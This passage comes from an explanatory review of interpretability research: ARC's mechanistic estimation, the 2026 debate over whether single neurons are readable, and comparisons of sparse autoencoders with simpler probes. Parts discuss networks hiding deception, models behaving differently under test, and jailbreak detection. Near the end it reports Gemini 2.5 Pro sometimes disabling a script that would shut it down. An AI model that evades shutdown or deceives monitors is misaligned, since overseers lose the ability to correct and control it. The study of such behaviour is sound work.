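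Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find. They think the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often disagree with each other and find circuits that aren't faithful. But these problems could also arise because the methods are poor, or because several circuits fit the same behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues also say their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks.

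It is also unclear how often anyone needs the smallest circuit. In the spam filter with two redundant neurons, each of the smallest circuits left out half of the mechanism. Researchers can instead verify a circuit that someone has already found. *Certified Circuits* cites 2026 work by Hadad and colleagues, who certify that a given circuit remains faithful when its input changes slightly. This guarantee is much weaker than one about all inputs, but researchers can obtain it for a particular trained network.

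### Systems with no shortcut

Another argument for pessimism borrows an idea from ecology. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. The Earth's orbit is not like this, because astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far in the future without working through every moment in between. Ecosystems may be irreducible. An ecologist might predict the overall mix of trees in a forest but not which tree will fill a particular gap.

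If an AI agent acting in the world is also irreducible, no one can predict its behaviour faster by studying its circuits than by running it in the same environment. People who hold this view think simplified models could still make reliable predictions, but only about broad tendencies. They would rather base safety plans on simple measures, such as limiting what an AI system can do, than on a detailed reading of its internals.

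The argument relies on a resemblance between networks and living things, and nobody has proved that trained networks are irreducible. Even if they are, some questions about them may have easy answers. Nobody can reliably predict a strong chess program's next move without doing a similar amount of calculation. But if the code only picks from a list of legal moves, anyone who reads it knows the program will never make an illegal one. Irreducibility is a much bigger obstacle to detailed predictions than to guarantees like this. But the chess program has this guarantee because a programmer wrote the restriction into its code, and nobody writes a list of safe actions into a language model's weights.

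### Whether training produces easier networks

Dmitry Vaintrob answers several sweeping objections in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. He accepts that a network could in theory hide deception so well that no inspection would reveal it, much as good encryption hides a message. But he points out that training produces only networks that gradual learning can reach, and he expects these to be much easier to analyse than the worst case. Similarly, programmers have proved that some important real programs work as intended, even though no method can prove what every possible program will do.

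The software comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Programmers try to write code that other people can follow, especially when they plan to verify it, but ordinary training doesn't optimize networks to be understandable.

Vaintrob largely agrees with Hendrycks and Hiscott about neuron-by-neuron understanding. He thinks a complete account at that level is neither likely nor desirable. He hopes instead that networks have what physicists call separation of scales. An engineer can work out whether a bridge is stable without studying the crystals in its steel, because the crystals affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities, such as heat and strain. Deception is a high-level behaviour, and if only a few such behaviours are active for each word a model writes, checking every word for deception might take little work.

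Vaintrob calls this kind of story a "plausible myth" and doesn't claim it is more likely than not. That is enough to answer someone who says interpretability can't work, since one plausible way for it to work is a counterexample, but it is a weaker answer to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who mostly argue that the research is a bad bet. Vaintrob is most sympathetic to the objection that there isn't enough time. He thinks transformative AI will very likely arrive before researchers have even messy methods for tracking deception.

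### Explanations that nobody has to read

ARC accepts that people will never fully understand large networks and tries to do without human understanding. Under the plan in ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation of a network could be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible. A computer program would use the explanation to estimate something people care about, such as how often the network will do something catastrophic.

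Suppose a model causes a disaster only when three independent conditions hold at once, and each has a probability of one in a million. The probability of disaster is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

A tester using random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ of them to see one disaster. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

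ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure and doesn't assume that the network behaves the same on untested inputs as on tested ones, though ARC admits it has no formal definition. For example, suppose a network has a million possible inputs, and an initial estimate from its weights puts the average output at 0. A researcher then tries 100 random inputs and gets 1 every time. Most statisticians would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to 0.0001 (100/1,000,000) until someone found a reason in the weights to expect the same output from the other inputs. This would be unreasonable in an opinion poll, but it makes more sense for a model that may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

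In June 2026, the ARC researcher who discussed AlphaZero described the whole plan. Developers would watch a model during training, identify new structure as it appeared in the weights, and pass this information to the estimator as "advice". They would then train the model to make its estimated probability of catastrophe acceptably small. They would need to watch training because most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a finished network's weights were scrambled like that, inspecting them would be hopeless, but the network's structure might be visible while it was forming.

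So far, ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. A single neuron illustrates the principle. Suppose its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This can be calculated without running the neuron, whereas an average over 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.006.

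ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* extends this kind of calculation through many layers and corrects for how activations depart from a bell curve. On randomised networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Running a system is therefore not always the most efficient way to predict its average behaviour. These networks are much simpler than an agent acting in the world, so the result doesn't refute the argument from irreducibility.

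The departures that the method ignores can become much more important with training, and ARC doesn't yet know how to write the advice that would correct for them. The researcher who described the plan concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of this problem. ARC also hasn't spent much time on real-world inputs, which don't follow a convenient bell curve.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, so that large networks differ from the systems physicists and mathematicians study only in being more complex. He thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, and he gives this less than even odds. Adolfi and colleagues raise the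 same concern about circuits, that an explanation can exist and still be too hard to find. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers redundant.

If ARC succeeded, developers would still have to decide whether to trust an estimate based on an explanation that none of them could read. They could check the estimator against ordinary tests for events that happen once in a thousand runs, but for an event that happens once in 10¹⁸ runs, they would have to rely on the theory behind the estimator.

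## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons can be read

ARC's plan assumes that nobody will be able to read a large network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argued that people can already read most of a large network one neuron at a time. Cammarata works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, and had earlier helped persuade the field of the opposite.

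### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Early work on image classifiers treated the neuron as the natural unit to study. If one neuron responds to wheels and another to windows, and both feed a third, a researcher can guess that the third responds to cars. But Chris Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues found neurons in the classifier InceptionV1 that responded to unrelated things, the most famous being one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret.

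The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, the usual explanation for them. Suppose a network has two neurons and must record two features, cat and car. It could use one neuron for each, or it could store cat + car in one and cat − car in the other. In the second arrangement, both neurons respond to both features, but there are as many neurons as features, so there is no superposition. Adding the two activations and halving the result recovers "cat" exactly.

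Superposition means that there are more features than neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how this could work in small artificial networks. Three features can share two neurons, for example, if each feature has its own direction:

(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2), (−1/2, −√3/2)

When only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds up the results. This gives 1 for the first feature and −1/2 for each of the others, and replacing negative numbers with zero removes the errors. Two neurons can therefore record three features perfectly if the features occur one at a time. If the first two occur together, the activations are (1/2, √3/2), and the next layer reads each of them as 1/2 instead of 1. Researchers call this kind of error "interference".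 The method works well when features are so rare that they seldom occur together.

Larger networks could represent far more features with little interference between any two, because two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016.

If networks work like this, researchers learn very little from knowing which features share a neuron. The grouping is accidental, because any of the three features could have had any of the three directions. Cammarata compares such a network to a knot that researchers have to untie before they can study anything.

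Two results from 2023, which Cammarata recalls in his essay, made neurons look hopeless to interpret in language models too. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

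*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two other reasons why researchers moved on from single neurons: the way a network represents a concept seemed to change from one layer to the next, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained the image classifier AlexNet less well than principal components did. Most of the field turned to sparse autoencoders and other methods that learn new units from the activations.

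### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata now thinks that he and his colleagues misread their examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he argues that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. The original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. He and Olah thought the car feature was stored there for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

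He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He kept the size and training data the same, and he describes 99 to 100% of the neurons in the new last layer as easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use the same neuron for unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have done this most. By his account, their neurons instead represented broader categories, such as cars in general, where a larger version had several neurons for particular kinds of car.

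The retraining is better evidence than the reinterpretation of old examples, because it changes a suspected cause and keeps the network's size and training data the same. It suggests that a shortage of neurons did not make InceptionV1's last layer unreadable. But the result depends on Cammarata's judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret, and the essay is presented as informal and as a working hypothesis.

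He explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new patterns that build on those it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

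With enough intermediate steps, a person can connect almost any two things, so the claim that these uses are related could become impossible to disprove. Cammarata partly guards against this by watching neurons as they develop. If "diy" was a step on the way, it should appear in the neuron's activations after "iy" and before "do it yourself". He says that even the least legible neurons he could find in the original InceptionV1 design grew into "reasonable, adjacent territory", though this again relies on his own judgment of what is reasonable.

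### The 90% estimate

For language models, his main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do mainly one thing, often with a few minor variants. Another 7% do two related things, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3.

A pole is the positive or negative half of a neuron's range. Neurons in many recent language models multiply two numbers, and the result can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts the two signs separately. This is reasonable because they push the rest of the network in opposite directions, but it affects the percentage counted as clean. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) have two clean poles. Some of those neurons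 would still have two functions, one for each sign.

Cammarata included a rough figure because early reviewers felt lost without one, but he warns against taking it too seriously. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what the auditor regards as one thing. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds more weakly to other voyages and to the steam engines of the period. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came before the word "boat". The analysis tool had missed the connection because it looked only at the preceding text.

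Other work suggests that the threshold could matter a great deal. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes many neurons in language models as responding to several distinct patterns. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even neurons closely tied to one concept were polysemantic, and that different concepts produced activations in ranges with little overlap. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 8 for tax law and about 3 for cricket. An auditor who looks only at values above 5 will report one concept, while an auditor who looks at everything above 1 will report two, and both reports will be accurate. Whether the second concept deserves attention depends partly on how activations of 3 affect what the model does, which researchers can measure.

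### What Goodfire measured

Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. Cammarata is one of its five authors. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested whether weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for every token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2 in the usual units would rise to about 2.06, and the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

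So most activations contribute little to the average prediction. But the average could hide large effects in rare cases. The rise would be the same if predictions for 99 tokens in 100 didn't change and the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 330 for the other one. Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about unusual situations therefore applies to weak activations too.

Next, Tigges and colleagues studied each neuron's role in the network's circuits by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped its activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

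They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages in which the neuron was active from random text. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

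The 73% is the most informative of these results because it concerns the neuron's effect on the model. The 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" would usually pass even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's ski resorts. Passages about Colorado that don't activate the neuron would make a harder test. Using a description to write text that strongly activates a neuron shows that the description captures something that drives the neuron, but not that it is complete. If a neuron responded to both cats and cars, someone who knew only about the cats could still write text that strongly activates it.

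Scores like these also need to be compared with scores for units that nobody expects to be special. When Bolukbasi and colleagues examined BERT, people found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons, and Heap and colleagues got good explanation scores from randomised transformers. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their circuit analysis, which is the right kind of control, but their summary gives the 95% and 73% without a corresponding figure for random directions. Readers need that figure to know how much of the success is due to neurons.

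Goodfire has a commercial interest in the conclusion that networks are readable, but similar evidence has come from elsewhere. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons could be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. In a task like the Dallas example, they found small groups of neurons that linked a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

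### Judging neurons by what they add

In a study released from Anthropic's Fellows programme on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap asked what a neuron contributes to the model's output once it is active, whereas most earlier researchers had asked which texts activate it.

An MLP neuron always multiplies the same fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to translate these lists into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of activating texts would make the neuron look polysemantic, but its contribution is the same in both cases. An existing automated description, based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention John.

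They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a different quantity from Cammarata's 90%. Someone could accept the 1% figure and still say the John neuron has several functions, because it helps with both computer security and the Bible.

The study also weakens the two other reasons for abandoning neurons. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a computation spread across many neurons can still have readable parts.

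A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seemed to conceal dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. These uses require finding a few neurons whose effects are predictable, which is possible even if not every neuron has one job.

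### More neurons per token

Goodfire's result on weak activations came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The study allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four families of dense models (those without separate experts). In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. The increase was about sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite. The increases differ partly because some families cover a wider range of sizes. The largest Gemma 3 model has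 100 times as many weights as the smallest, while the largest Granite model has four times as many.

At five seconds per activation, a person would need almost 400 hours to look through the 286,000 activations for one token. A full account of what a model is doing therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron has a perfect label. The number of activations doesn't make any single neuron less readable, though, and a narrow question, such as one about verb agreement, may involve only a hundred neurons.

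The replication also qualifies Goodfire's figure of 7.8%, which leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the share of the model's active neurons being kept rose to about 18%. When the replication ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit. That is still a small minority, so the main finding holds in a weaker form.

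The router's sorting of tokens may explain why the experts' neurons seem unusually selective, with their strongest activations on only a few different tokens. A neuron that receives only legal text will naturally seem to specialise in law. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

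### Superposition between the neurons

Even if single neurons can be read, superposition may still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks something like it occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

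Linsefors argues, in part, that the residual stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. A transformer with 32 layers of 16,000 neurons has 512,000 neurons, all of which might write to a residual stream of only 4,000 numbers, so they can't each have a direction perpendicular to all the others. She also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. She adds that a Goodfire method for breaking a network's weights into parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons. If the MLPs were computing with more features than neurons, one would expect it to find more.

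Anthropic researchers were still describing neurons as polysemantic in August 2026. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) also identifies a problem that would remain even if every unit were perfectly readable. The units pass information through the crowded residual stream, so the weights can show strong connections between units that never work together on real text. Likewise, in the arrangement of three features in two neurons, the first feature changes the reading of the second by −1/2, although the task requires no connection between them.

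A researcher who reads a network's weights as a wiring diagram would therefore find many connections that do nothing useful. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study such connections, hoping that researchers could eventually identify and remove them. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's good news applies to the parts of the network but not to the connections between them. Descriptions of the parts may then not be enough to explain the whole network, as ARC found with its network of 432 weights.

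### The critics

The essay got an enthusiastic reception online, where one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. The experts whom MIT Technology Review quoted on 19 October were less enthusiastic. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the article, Christopher Potts said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports his view that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

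All of this came before Goodfire's technical paper and the Anthropic study. Potts's complaint about a hunch was fair in October, but is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues have published measurements. His other point holds up better, because even with a label for every neuron, researchers would still have difficulty working out what hundreds of thousands of them do together.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both could be right. Someone could know 90% of the words in a foreign language and still understand almost nothing of a physics textbook written in it. Neither figure has an agreed unit, though, and it is hard to see how anyone could count "inner workings" precisely enough to support 0.01%. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far, that the claims aren't a full solution, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons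 matter.

Another objection, from testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is that descriptions that work on ordinary documents are not enough, because safety researchers want to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that neuron 221 seemed to mean something different in each dataset is a good reason to run these tests.

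### How much depends on "one thing"

Researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a neuron has "one job". An agreed definition would settle part of this dispute, as Lipton's complaint about undefined terms suggests. Cammarata mentions neurons that respond to related idioms in two languages, and no experiment can determine whether that is one job or two. The John neuron has one job if researchers count outputs and at least two if they count subjects. Whether larger models are cleaner also depends on what is counted, because they need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

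Cammarata therefore has a point when he says that the exact percentage matters less than why things share a neuron. Superposition and recursive generalisation explain the sharing differently, and the difference is testable. If a network packs features together arbitrarily, retraining it from a different random start should often produce different combinations, because many packings work about equally well. Cats might share a neuron with cars in one copy and with kettles in another. If a V shape explains the original neuron, cats and cars should keep sharing a neuron after retraining. A plain drawing of the V should also activate the neuron, and a cat's face with the V covered should not.

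Researchers can test whether a neuron's uses are related without agreeing on a definition of "related". They could show people pairs of texts that activate the same neuron for apparently different reasons, mixed with pairs from two different neurons, and ask which pairs belong together. A strict judge would accept fewer pairs than a lenient one, but each would apply the same standard to both kinds. If uses are packed into neurons arbitrarily, judges should accept both kinds at about the same rate.

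inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim. If it finds 60%, say, the lower figure could mean that Cammarata was wrong or merely that the new judges were stricter, and a set of mixed pairs would help to tell which.

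## How interpretability methods compare with simpler ones

A correct label for a neuron or a feature isn't necessarily useful. In the tests that accompanied Shone and Dunlap's study, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so someone who only wanted a detector had little reason to use neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have also done badly in several similar comparisons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction in 2025 partly because of these results.

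### What a baseline can show

Since nobody can check an SAE's features against a language model's true ones, most researchers had relied on proxies, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) suggests the more practical test of whether SAEs improve results on some task where success is hard to fake, as they should if they help people understand a model.

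Suppose a researcher claims that a feature in an email model tracks phishing. If people have already labelled a thousand emails, the researcher can count how many of the phishing emails the feature catches and compare that with a simple baseline, such as a search for the word "password". The feature might catch 90% and the search 92%. This comparison requires only the labels, not knowledge of whether the model "really" has a phishing feature, which may be impossible to settle.

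Comparing a method with a simpler baseline tests whether the method was worth the extra effort, while comparing it with a randomised network tests whether a result depends on anything the network learned. An explanation can be true even if the baseline performs better. A phishing feature might be exactly what a researcher says it is and still detect phishing less well than a word search, perhaps because the model has other features for other kinds of phishing.

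### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. The requests often came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safeguards. The team trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks not used in training. Some of the new prompts, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters, only looked harmful.

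The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers expected SAEs to do better on the new prompts. A detector built from a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than a probe that can draw on thousands of activations.

Each detector's score was the probability that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the new ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. Detectors with about 20 features could, and they also did well on prompts similar to those, but they were clearly worse than the linear probe on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the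 gap.

One reason is that SAEs lose information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on new ones. With the larger loss, the probe would rank about one pair in twenty in the wrong order.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the researchers had used them to help prepare the data. In an early version of the dataset, one of the best SAE features for telling harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this difference and others like it before the final test. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks too.

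Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAEs had performed worse. The SAEs might have missed important concepts, or "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which tool to use for this task, but much weaker evidence about whether SAE features are real. The team lowered the priority of SAE research, though it didn't consider SAEs useless.

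### More than a hundred other tasks

A single task could have been a bad match for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They also trained five standard kinds of classifier on the model's ordinary activations as baselines.

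The researchers imagined a practitioner who, for each dataset, trains every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and scores it on separate test data. They compared the results when the practitioner had only baselines with the results when the practitioner also had SAE probes. Choosing the method on validation data avoids mistaking luck for a real advantage, which can happen when someone tries many SAEs and reports the one with the best test score.

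With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the score because the method with the best validation score isn't always the best on new data.

The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, or flipped up to half of the labels at random. On average, SAEs brought no meaningful improvement under any of these conditions. SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary linear probe on eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, such as cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

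One advantage of SAE probes is that people can see what they rely on. One probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's score on altered text by 0.024. But simpler methods provided many of the same insights. For example, the texts that scored highest on a linear probe revealed similar flaws in the datasets.

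Anthropic researchers found that SAEs were slightly better than linear probes at detecting misuse related to biology, because their SAE detector used evidence from the whole prompt. But according to Smith and colleagues, the 113-dataset study found no consistent advantage over probes that can also use the whole prompt. SAEs did beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, but the DeepMind team considers this a rather niche task. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the same team as the 113-dataset study, allows that some future kind of SAE might be more useful than current ones.

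### Steering a model towards a topic

Features might still be useful for controlling a model, as when Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make a model work a given concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, with 500 for each of four layers across two models.

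Another language model judged each answer. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the user's question gets zero. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall. A separate test measured how well each method could detect a concept in a text, where guessing would again score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1.

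| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trains small changes to activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA (trains a small number of extra weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
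| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

The SAEs were far behind prompting, although not every simple method beat them. Steering with a linear probe's direction scored only 0.098.

The poor detection score was partly due to the published labels. When Wu and colleagues used examples instead of the labels to choose a feature for each concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering did not improve, so a feature that reliably detects a concept may still be a poor way to produce it. Counting words detected concepts almost as well without looking inside the model, which suggests that much of the detection test depended on vocabulary.

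### New comparisons in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They relabelled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag posts by topic. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active in many posts with that tag and few without it. After discarding rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches and ran AxBench's steering test. With topics from several of the site's forums, the SAEs did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting.

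The two studies answer different questions, however. AxBench started with a set of concepts and measured how well each method could produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen chose topics for which they had already found a good feature, and tuned the strength of each feature on more sample answers than AxBench used. Their simpler labels also raised the scores for prompting. Their study shows that some SAE features steer well, but someone who needs a model to discuss a particular topic can't assume that one will fit.

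They think prompting is hard to beat because developers train models to follow prompts. They also describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to a model and see little use for it in finished products. They value steering more as a way to check labels. If strengthening the "baseball" feature makes a model talk about baseball, the label is unlikely to be an accident of the dataset, unlike the descriptions of BERT's neuron 221.

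Prompting is less attractive when we can't trust the model to explain itself. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 models to make decisions by hidden rules, so the researchers knew the right explanation for each one. AI agents saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool.

When the models explained their rules honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a misleading one, the kinds of methods that produce saliency maps raised the agents' accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Relevance patching, a related technique, helped most. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

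This modestly supports looking inside models, since doing so helped in the situation that worries safety researchers. Zhong and colleagues also warn that many earlier evaluations never checked whether questioning the model alone would have been enough, so some apparent successes of interpretability tools may be due to the questions asked alongside them.

### DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability

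Researchers at Google DeepMind once hoped for much fuller explanations. In 2023, a team there studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The team found attention heads that did this, but its explanation only partly accounted for their behavior when random letters replaced the usual A, B, C and D.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the interpretability team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. Neel Nanda and his colleagues were disappointed with the progress of such work, including their own. They thought most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, long written reasoning and tool use. Models had also started to do things worth studying directly, such as noticing when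 they were being tested.

Their experience with SAEs was another reason. They had spent much of 2024 on designs that rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of active features. The scores improved, but they could not say what anyone could do with a more accurate SAE. They learned more from trying to use SAEs on tasks, as in the harmful-request experiment.

The team now starts from a goal that would help things go well with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board. One such goal is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researchers choose a proxy task, something they can measure on a current model that should indicate progress towards the goal. For example, they might take a current model that behaves better when it notices it is being tested and try to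 suppress that effect.

A proxy task can be misleading. The team describes a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes something like "I should lie now". This detector could score very well and still miss every lie that matters. The team recommends asking in advance whether success on the task would change anyone's mind about the larger goal.

It also recommends starting with the simplest methods and inventing new ones only when those fail. In one experiment, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it in the prompt that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

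This is a sensible way to solve problems, but it makes the field harder to judge. Google DeepMind says its programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that the name is unimportant. But the name matters to someone deciding whether to fund research on activations, because success from reading a model's written reasoning is no evidence that research on activations works.

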